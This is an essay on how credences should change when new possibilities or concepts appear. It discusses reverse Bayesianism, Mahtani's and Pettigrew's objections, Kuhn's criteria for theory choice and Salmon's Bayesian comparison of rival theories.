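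Leaving the number open also avoids a problem raised by the philosopher John Earman, that successive theories would use up the catch-all's probability. Suppose the inspector sets aside 0.10 for unknown hypotheses, and each new one takes half of what remains. The first gets 0.05, but the fifth gets only about 0.003. But strong evidence can make up for a low starting probability. If she had given the contaminated strips 0.05 and each kind of kitchen 0.45, the strips would still have ended up about 350 times as probable as the careless kitchen.

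A different objection is that people may not understand a catch-all well enough to have a credence in it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that a person can make sense of "none of these" only if she grasps the whole range of possibilities from which "these" have been removed. By assumption, she cannot describe some of those possibilities.

De Canson gives the best reply in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. In one example, someone who has never heard of short stories is given a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If she knows that the giver loves experimental writing, she may have good reason to think it is neither, even though she can't say what else it might be. De Canson adds that people often have credences in theories they barely understand. Someone with no training in physics may know two rival theories only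 by name and understand them no better than "some other theory".

De Canson seems right that people can have a credence in a catch-all. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models someone like this, who suspects that her beliefs are incomplete but doesn't know what is missing.

For each action, she has a credence that it will produce a surprise, and she has a best guess at how much it would be worth to learn something she could not have foreseen.

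But a credence in the catch-all is not a credence in any particular theory it covers. Before he had heard of oxygen, Priestley could have thought it 20 per cent likely that every existing account of burning was wrong. That 20 per cent would have been the most he could later give Lavoisier's theory without lowering his credence in the accounts he already knew, but he could not have learned anything about oxygen from it.

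### Adding a possibility and dividing one

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reach a similar rule about ratios without using a catch-all. They start from conditionalization, which removes possibilities and keeps the proportions among the rest. Their rule also keeps the proportions among the old possibilities when new ones appear.

The gardener who kept worm-like creatures in a jar ended the month with credences of 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12 in her three hypotheses. She might now realise that the creatures could be very young millipedes, which are neither worms nor insects, and give this a credence of 0.10, or she might instead learn to distinguish fly larvae from beetle larvae. The table shows what reverse Bayesianism requires in each case.

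| Hypothesis | Before | After adding millipedes | After dividing the larvae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young of the large earthworms | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Full-grown, smaller species | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.08 |
| Insect larvae | 0.12 | 0.108 | 0.12 (flies 0.07, beetles 0.05) |
| Millipedes | None | 0.10 | None |

When she adds millipedes, each old credence falls by a tenth. When she divides the larvae, the old credences don't change, and she only has to divide the 0.12 among the kinds of larvae. In both cases, young earthworms remain ten times as probable as a smaller species. This seems reasonable, because neither discovery is evidence about which of the two is more likely.

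De Canson thinks both cases are divisions, since the gardener gets the millipede hypothesis by dividing "something else". But the table showed no initial credence for "something else", so on de Canson's view it left out one of the gardener's hypotheses.

Karni and Vierø define a possibility by the outcome each available action would lead to. Two actions and two outcomes give four possibilities. Adding a third outcome gives nine, including the original four. Adding a third action instead gives eight, because each of the original four divides in two. Columbus's voyage is one of their examples of a new outcome, since he could not have listed the discovery of an unknown continent among its possible results. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, was a new action with familiar outcomes, such as electricity and explosions.

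Karni and Vierø derive the rule from people's choices. Suppose the gardener prefers a bet that pays $10 if the creatures are young earthworms to one that pays $10 if they are insect larvae. Neither bet pays anything if they are millipedes, so learning about millipedes should not change which bet she prefers. Karni and Vierø prove that anyone whose preferences stay constant in this way and who meets the usual conditions for rational choice will keep the old ratios. The argument depends on the assumption that the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, which critics of the rule dispute.

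The rule also applies to possibilities that people had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever bred in the water. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the doctors gave zero credence to a link between the bowls and the disease. Unlike conditionalization, this rule lets people raise a credence from zero while keeping their other credences in the same proportions to one another.

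Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much credence a new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where priors come from either. That is fair, but it means the gardener has to use her own judgment to arrive at 0.10 for millipedes.

### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson give a case in which someone only divides her old possibilities but should still change the ratios between her degrees of belief in them. She knows that the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to her that the language might be easy or hard to follow. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she should become more confident in a thriller relative to a comedy.

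Suppose she began with a credence of 0.50 in each genre. She now has a credence of 0.80 that the film's language is easy, and thinks that an easy film has a 0.70 chance of being a thriller and a hard one a 0.30 chance. Her credence in a thriller should be (0.80 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.30) = 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for a comedy, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept the two credences equal.

Defenders might say that she always knew enough about the owner to work this out. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have done so before she thought of the difficulty of the language. Defenders might also split the episode into two steps, in which she first notices the new distinction without changing her ratios and then revises them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the revision. In their view, the old ratios should hold only where the new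 possibilities are irrelevant to comparing the old ones.

Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that a formal version of this restriction still gives the wrong answer in some cases. In one of her examples, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it must be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In her other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin that you assume has a lion on the tails side. You then learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge instead. The table shows reasonable credences for both cases, with invented numbers for the new possibilities.

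| Singer | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | None | 0.2 | Stonehenge | None | 0.2 |

A rule that preserved every ratio would keep your credence in "Bob" equal to your credence in "a tenant", and your credence in "lion" equal to your credence in "tails", leaving no credence for the other tenant or Stonehenge. You should instead preserve the ratio of the landlord to Bob in the flat case and the ratio of heads to tails in the coin case. But the two cases have the same logical structure, so Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction on the rule could give the right answer in both.

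The difference seems to come from your reasons for the original credences. You gave Bob and the landlord equal credences because you knew of two people who might be singing. You gave heads and tails equal credences because the coin was fair, and the picture on one side doesn't affect that.

Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor who learns that the flat has another tenant may be only mildly surprised, while a close friend who has often stayed there would be astonished. She suggests that the two may have had different credences all along that there was another tenant. If so, conditionalization might explain the change after all, at least when new evidence brought the possibility to mind.

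In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) draws a different lesson from Mahtani's cases. He separates the change in what a person is aware of from the extension of her beliefs to the new possibilities, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second.

Economists have also restricted the rule. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) concerns someone who offers contracts to an agent whose costs she doesn't know. The agent may have a selfish reason for mentioning costs she had never considered, so his mentioning them is itself evidence. In this model, she keeps the old ratios only among the possibilities she still can't rule out.

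### Starting again with new priors

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, doubts that any strict rule connects the old credences with the new ones. He imagines someone who knows nothing about her friend Jan's politics and gives credence 1/3 to each of liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks she might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because she would have done so if she had known about them from the start. Her credence that Jan is a liberal would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

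This example is less convincing than Mahtani's. If she next learned of five varieties of conservative, the same reasoning would give her eight positions and raise her credence that Jan is a conservative from 1/4 to 5/8, even though she would still know nothing about how common any position is. Pettigrew claims only that dividing credences equally in this way is permissible, but the result depends heavily on which positions have names.

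His more general argument does not depend on the example. If the evidence allows more than one reasonable set of credences, a person's old credences should constrain her new ones only while she still sees the world through them. Discovering a new possibility can make her step back and reconsider them.

She may even find a flaw in her old credences. Suppose she has a credence of 1/3 in each of the three original positions, and then realises that Jan might be a leftist. At her old credences, she would pay £1 for each of three bets: one that pays £3 if Jan is a liberal, one that pays £3 if Jan is a centrist, and one that pays £3 if Jan is a conservative. She gets her £3 back if Jan is any of these and loses it if Jan is a leftist, so she can lose money but cannot gain any.

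Pettigrew does not think she must then reconsider everything. Her credences about how many white rhinos are left in the wild would have been the same if she had known about leftists all along, so she has no reason to change them.

### When the old concept does not survive

These proposals differ about credences, but in all of them a person starts with a set of propositions and adds others. Even Steele and Stefánsson, who allow almost any credence to change, define awareness growth as adding new basic propositions while keeping all the old ones.

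This assumption is fair for many conceptual changes. Children who learn the breeds of dog, or learn to count, can still have the thoughts they had before, and a new Copernican can still consider the claim that Mars goes round the earth. The rules can apply in all these cases, as long as the new concepts give no reason to change the ratios.

The assumption fails when one concept divides into two and the original goes out of use. Suppose a child saw the small steel block balance the larger aluminum one and concluded that the two metals were equally heavy kinds of stuff. She had a credence of 0.80 in this, 0.15 in steel being heavier and 0.05 in aluminum being heavier. Years later, she has separated weight from density. She remembers the blocks but has no other evidence about the two metals. We ignore doubts about the balance and her memory. The table shows what her credences should now be if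 her old claims were about the weights of the blocks, and what they should be if the claims were about the densities of the metals.

| Her old claim | Old credence | New credence, as a claim about weight | New credence, as a claim about density |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are equally heavy | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Steel is heavier | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Aluminum is heavier | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of 0.80 to 0.15 changes on both readings, and she would be wrong to preserve it. Her credence in the two readings combined has to be 0, because two blocks of different sizes can't have both the same weight and the same density. A defender of the rule could say that it covers only propositions that survive the change, and that none of these did. That would save the rule, but it would then give her no guidance about the claims whose meaning changed.

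On de Canson's view, every old proposition survives, because a new distinction only divides existing propositions. This is natural if propositions are sets of possible worlds, since the worlds don't depend on what anyone thinks. But it requires the child's old claim to have picked out a definite set of worlds. Her concept of heaviness applied clearly when weight and density agreed, but not when they disagreed, as they did with these two blocks, so she may have had no definite proposition in mind for the new distinction to divide.

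Mahtani's appeal to unconscious attitudes doesn't help much here either, and she explicitly sets aside radically new concepts and childhood learning. You had all the concepts you needed to think of another tenant before the idea occurred to you, but it is much harder to believe that a four-year-old already has an attitude towards density.

Open-minded Bayesianism does better in one respect, because it lets an adult who doesn't share the children's concept test their prediction that equal-sized pieces of the two metals would balance. Wenmackers and Romeijn identify a hypothesis with the probabilities it assigns to possible observations and ignore the theory behind it, so she can include the children's prediction among her hypotheses.

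This works because both sides can describe the observation in the same way, as the beam staying level or not. Wenmackers and Romeijn say they have not dealt with changes in the set of possible observations, which they regard as more radical. Such a change may be needed when scientists first learn to measure heat separately from temperature.

Pettigrew's approach relies least on the old concepts. The child can ignore her old credence of 0.80, set new priors over claims about weight and density, and then update them on everything she remembers. The level beam and the different sizes of the blocks will make her sure that steel is denser.

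## Choosing between theories that use different concepts

Pettigrew's approach allows someone with new concepts to set new priors and reconsider all her old evidence, but it doesn't explain why she should use the new concepts. By the 1780s a chemist could understand both Priestley's terms and Lavoisier's, and still had to decide which to use. Critics accused Kuhn of reducing such decisions to mob psychology. He replied that they had misunderstood him, and in 1977 he set out the reasons he thought scientists have for choosing one theory over another.

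### Kuhn's five values

Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, quotes Kuhn's list of what makes a scientific theory good:

- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related things.
- **Scope:** it explains much more than its inventors designed it to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
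- **Fruitfulness:** it leads scientists to new phenomena or relationships.

The wave theory of light was fruitful in this sense. William Rowan Hamilton used it to calculate that a narrow ray sent through certain crystals in exactly the right direction should spread into a cone. Nobody had seen this until Humphrey Lloyd tried it in 1833.

Kuhn gave two reasons why the list doesn't produce a single ranking. Scientists can disagree about how a value applies to a particular case, and the values can conflict. In a chapter of Nola and Sankey's *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend* (2000), the philosopher John Worrall illustrates both points with Copernicus's theory. It became clearly more accurate than Ptolemy's only after Kepler, Galileo and others had worked on it, so they must have taken it up for other reasons. It was simpler in one sense, but Ptolemy's agreed better with the physics of the time,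 in which the earth stood still.

Kuhn concluded that each scientist's decision also depends on personal judgment, and that there are always "at least some good reasons for each possible choice". The word "always" seems too strong. Worrall's counterexample is creationism, for which it is hard to find a good scientific reason today.

Worrall also thinks that Kuhn treated several decisions as one when he wrote of "choosing" a theory. In the 1830s the physicist David Brewster admitted that the wave theory of light had accounted for the evidence better than the particle theory. He still didn't believe it, partly because it required an invisible ether throughout space. He had discovered that some substances absorb very particular colors. One of them let through red light with refractive indices of 1.6272 and 1.6274 in flint glass, but stopped the light in between. Brewster couldn't see how an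 ether would do that, so he hoped that someone would revive the particle theory.

Worrall considers Brewster right about the evidence and right to doubt the ether, but wrong about the particle theory, whose supporters had run out of ideas. Brewster had clearly learned the wave theory's concepts, since he could say exactly what it failed to explain. So a scientist can have good reason to learn a theory's concepts without good reason to believe the theory. Organising one's own work around those concepts requires more than a good reason to learn them.

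Kuhn came to think that this further reason could only be practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the structure of a lexicon as a convention and denied that any shared measure could show that statements in one lexicon are closer to the truth than statements in another. On this view, truth and falsity apply to statements such as "Mars is a planet" but not to the division of the sky into planets, stars and satellites.

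A practical reason can still depend on facts. Grouping Mars with the earth is useful to astronomers because learning how one moves helps them predict how the other does. If the two moved in unrelated ways, the grouping would be useless for this purpose, whatever people agreed to call them. Evidence can therefore favor one set of kinds over another even if neither set is true or false.

### Salmon's ratios

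Kuhn asked whether all rational scientists use the same rule to work out how probable a theory is, or whether each might use a different one. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Salmon suggests that they could all use Bayes' rule but put different numbers into it.

Salmon thinks that many of the considerations Kuhn had in mind enter as prior probabilities. Before testing a theory, scientists judge whether it is the sort of theory that tends to succeed. For example, if gravity spreads out evenly from a body, at twice the distance it covers a sphere with four times the surface area, so one would expect it to be a quarter as strong. This made Newton's law plausible before anyone checked it against the planets. Salmon wants priors to reflect a scientist's experience of which hypotheses have worked, and not influences such as a hangover or a dislike of the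 person who proposed the theory.

In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon assigns simplicity and consistency to the priors, and accuracy, scope and fruitfulness to the likelihoods (the probabilities of the evidence if each theory is true). His longer essay leaves scope out of the calculation, which seems better. Newton's laws cover more than Kepler's and Galileo's laws combined. But if we ignore some small corrections, Newton's laws imply Kepler's and Galileo's, so they can't be more probable than the laws they imply. Wide scope makes a theory more worth having if it is true, but it raises the theory's probability only when the theory turns out to be right about the extra cases.

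The likelihoods raise a difficulty that the catch-all hypothesis has already caused. Bayes' rule divides by P(E), the probability of the evidence, and P(E) depends partly on how probable the evidence would be if none of the theories so far formulated were true. Salmon thinks that nobody can estimate this without guessing the future history of science. But scientists usually compare theories with one another, as Kuhn had stressed, and for this they don't need P(E). For two theories T₁ and T₂, Bayes' rule gives

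P(T₁ given E) = P(E given T₁) × P(T₁) ÷ P(E)

P(T₂ given E) = P(E given T₂) × P(T₂) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), and the catch-all with it:

P(T₁ given E) ÷ P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) ÷ P(T₂)] × [P(E given T₁) ÷ P(E given T₂)]

Salmon applies this to astronomy. Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has phases ranging from a thin crescent to an almost full disk. This should happen if Venus goes round the sun, but not on Ptolemy's theory. Tycho Brahe had proposed a compromise, in which the other planets go round the sun while the sun goes round a motionless earth. Tycho's theory also implies these phases, so they can't help anyone choose between his theory and Copernicus's.

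Observations of the stars can help distinguish Copernicus's theory, in which the earth moves, from Tycho's, in which it stays still. If the earth moves, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly during the year, an effect called parallax. The best astronomers of the time looked for parallax and found none. Copernicans could answer only that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. The table shows the comparison for someone who at first finds Copernicus's theory twice as plausible as Tycho's and thinks that, if Copernicus is right, there is a 5 per cent chance that the stars are that distant. Both figures are invented.

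| Evidence | Probability if Copernicus is right | Probability if Tycho is right | Odds, Copernicus to Tycho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either observation | | | 2 to 1 |
| Venus has a wide range of phases | 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| The stars show no visible parallax | 0.05 | 1 | 1 to 10 |

She should now prefer Tycho's theory. Salmon thinks it was the best available until Newton. Astronomers first detected parallax in the nineteenth century, and the stars are indeed extremely far away.

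She can't work out from the ratio alone how probable either theory is. At odds of 1 to 10 she might have credences of 0.08 and 0.80, or of 0.01 and 0.10, depending on how much she leaves for theories nobody has thought of. So she can prefer Tycho's theory and still think it is probably false, much as Brewster thought the evidence favored a wave theory he didn't believe.

Other people may start with different odds, but Salmon replies that evidence often overwhelms such differences. Suppose someone thinks a coin is ten times as likely to be fair as to be biased so that it lands heads 63 per cent of the time. After 63 heads in 100 tosses, she should favor the hypothesis of bias by about 3 to 1, and after 315 heads in 500, by about 2.7 million to 1.

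But Worrall points out that for any finite amount of evidence, some prior will preserve an absurd opinion. Someone who began by favoring the fair coin by a trillion to one would still favor it after 500 tosses. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (2021) argues more generally that Bayesian reconstructions of Kuhn restate his problems without solving them. This criticism is partly fair to Salmon, who says himself that his formulas matter much less than the judgments behind the numbers. But the formulas do separate disagreements that Kuhn's list doesn't distinguish. Two astronomers can use them to find out whether they disagree about how plausible Copernicus's theory was to begin with or about how far away the stars might be.

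### Are the new theories really new?

Salmon admits that he hasn't dealt with incommensurability at all. His comparison needs priors for both theories, and before a scientific revolution nobody has a prior for the new one.

John Earman tried to fill this gap in 1993. In the passages that Worrall quotes, Earman describes revolutions as changes in the set of possibilities that scientists take seriously. In a mild revolution, the new theory was already among those possibilities, but nobody had worked it out. In a strong one, scientists have to enlarge the set to include the new theory.

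Earman thinks that conditionalization can't account for either kind, because it too would need a prior for the new theory. Scientists instead have to redistribute their credences over the old and new theories together. They have reasons for how they do this, but no formal rule, and Earman thinks they rely here on the personal judgments Kuhn described.

Worrall replies that Bayesians don't need to revise their theory, because they already idealise people as certain of every logical truth and may as well suppose that both sides in a revolution had the same possibilities in mind from the start. Earman makes this assumption easier to defend by conceding that the line between mild and strong revolutions is blurred, and that historians can usually describe both sides in one framework afterwards.

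Worrall adds that the supposition is often close to the truth. Aristarchus had put the sun at the center some eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Scientists had discussed wave theories of light for at least a century and a half before Brewster's time. Worrall also cites John Norton's argument that physicists could use new experiments and principles they already accepted to deduce that energy comes in fixed amounts. If so, Worrall says, the idea can hardly have been beyond their reach.

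The historical examples are good evidence that many revolutions required fewer new concepts than Kuhn suggested. The argument from deduction is weaker, because a deduction can't produce a substantive claim about oxygen from premises that don't mention it, unless someone defines "oxygen" along the way. In Norton's example, the physicists either already had the concepts they needed or introduced them during the argument.

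Worrall's idealization also has the same limit as assuming an ideal reasoner who can entertain every proposition from the start. The idealization is harmless for judging which theory the evidence favored, but it doesn't help with Earman's question of how real scientists should assign credences to a theory they have only just understood.

Worrall also worries that letting people start again with new credences would make it too easy to ignore evidence. He imagines a creationist whose confidence is falling as she learns about fossils. She comes to feel that her whole view of the subject has changed, so she sets new priors that favor creationism as strongly as ever. Pettigrew's version of starting again offers some protection against this. The creationist would have to set her priors as if she had not yet seen the evidence and then update on all of it, so the fossils would count against her theory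 again. She could remain confident in creationism only by choosing an even more extreme prior, and other people could object to that.

### Evidence that both sides can describe

A follower of Kuhn could raise a different objection to Salmon's comparison. The formula assumes that E means the same thing in both likelihoods. If the words in observation reports get their meaning from the scientists' theories, then E stands for one proposition in P(E given T₁) and another in P(E given T₂), and the ratio of the two doesn't compare how well the theories predict the same evidence. On this view, Bayesian comparison is incompatible with Kuhn's account of revolutions, whatever the priors.

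The objection fails if incommensurability affects only some words, as Kuhn's mature thesis holds, because the two sides can then usually describe the evidence in words they share. Both Tycho and a Copernican can report that a star has stayed in the same place. Priestley and Lavoisier can both report that a metal got heavier when it burned, even if they can't agree on what it gained or lost.

The separation of heat from temperature is a harder test because the disputed concepts are very close to what the instruments measure. Suppose someone with only a single notion of degree of heat mixes 100 grams of mercury at 50 °C with 100 grams of water at 20 °C. She averages the two readings and predicts 35 °C. Joseph Black's followers, who allow for how little heat mercury needs to warm up, predict 21 °C. Both sides can check their predictions by reading the thermometer. If a reading near 21 °C has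 a probability of 0.9 on the followers' theory and 0.001 on hers, getting that reading multiplies the odds by 900 in favor of theirs.

She can't work out the figure of 0.9 herself, because she doesn't yet understand the theory behind it. But she can watch the theory's supporters write down their prediction before each trial, and see that they keep getting it right while she doesn't. She can't learn from the thermometer what they mean by an amount of heat. Their success does give her a good reason to learn their concepts, and she can appreciate that reason before she has learned them.

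Feyerabend's main example, Brownian motion, also counts against the objection. He thought the kinetic theory's predictions could not logically contradict those of the older thermodynamics. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the jitter of the tiny particles as a crucial experiment between the two theories, one that favored the kinetic theory because it predicted something the older theory could not explain.

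Einstein predicted that in four times as long, a particle should on average end up about twice as far from where it started. To check this, an observer notes where a particle is and looks again later. The observer's report needn't mention heat or molecules, so supporters of both theories can accept it. The kinetic theory makes the observed pattern very probable. The older theory doesn't predict the pattern, so its supporters have to add some other cause, such as currents in the liquid. Unless they have an independent reason to expect that cause to produce exactly this pattern, their account will give the pattern a low probability.

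One result can therefore bear on both theories even if neither contradicts the other in Feyerabend's strict sense. Salmon's formula also fits Feyerabend's claim that scientists needed the rival theory to see why the jitter mattered, because calculating the formula's ratio requires two theories.

The objection still has some force when people lack a shared way to describe a result. A child and an adult who mean different things by "heavier" can agree on which side of a balance goes down, but someone has to think of that description, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply it.

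### Principles that make other claims possible

Comparing predictions in this way treats a theory as a single unit. Friedman (2002) argues in *Kant, Kuhn, And The Rationality Of Science* that some parts of a theory define what counts as possible within a science, and so allow scientists to test the other parts.

The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that Euclid's geometry and the basic laws of Newton's mechanics were fixed conditions of any science of nature. Einstein gave up both. By calling a principle a priori, Kant had meant both that nobody could ever revise it and that it helps to constitute the objects a science studies. In 1920 Hans Reichenbach responded to Einstein's physics by separating these two meanings and keeping only the second. Euclid's geometry has this constitutive role throughout space in Newton's physics, but in general relativity only the assumption that space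 is Euclidean in infinitely small regions has it.

Friedman contrasts this view with Quine's, in which scientists test all their beliefs together and merely give up some more reluctantly than others. Newton introduced the calculus, his laws of motion and the law of gravity to solve one problem, but the law of gravity depends on the other two in a way that they don't depend on it. The law of gravity describes a force. According to the laws of motion, a force changes a body's speed or direction, and Newton needed the calculus to describe that change from instant to instant. Without the laws of motion and the calculus, nobody could say what observation would count for or against the law of gravity. But a physicist who gave up the law of gravity could still use the laws of motion to test a replacement.

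The constitutive principles help to determine the hypothesis space, and evidence then shifts credences within it. This doesn't explain how anyone can have reasons for changing the principles themselves. Rudolf Carnap thought that scientists could answer questions within a framework by its own rules, but that the choice of a framework was a matter of convenience. That is close to Kuhn's later view of the lexicon. Friedman, however, thinks that philosophical reflection on the principles allows people in successive frameworks to reason with one another, even when the frameworks are otherwise incommensurable.

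Geometry is the best example of how earlier debate can prepare scientists for a theory that uses different concepts. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that experience could decide between Euclid's geometry and some of its rivals, although he thought all measurement presupposed a space of constant curvature. Henri Poincaré replied that no experiment could force the choice, and that physicists would keep Euclid's geometry because it was simpler. General relativity conflicts with both views, since it allows curvature to vary from place to place. But decades before Einstein needed a different geometry, both men were arguing about what measurement presupposes in terms a follower of Newton could understand. When Einstein proposed one, physicists already had some idea of what they would be giving up and why anybody might want to give it up.

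Such arguments can make a new framework intelligible and worth trying, but they don't oblige anyone to adopt it. A physicist could follow the whole debate about geometry and still keep Newton's theory. The choice then has to depend on evidence, some of which both sides can state in the same terms. Both could agree, for example, that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

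Friedman drew his account from mathematical physics, where it is relatively easy to say which principles the others depend on, but something similar may happen when children learn about weight. The principle that every piece of a material weighs something works rather like one of his constitutive principles, since without it a child can't make sense of the density of a grain of rice. Carol Smith's lessons support this principle with an argument from arithmetic the children already accept and with evidence from a sensitive balance.
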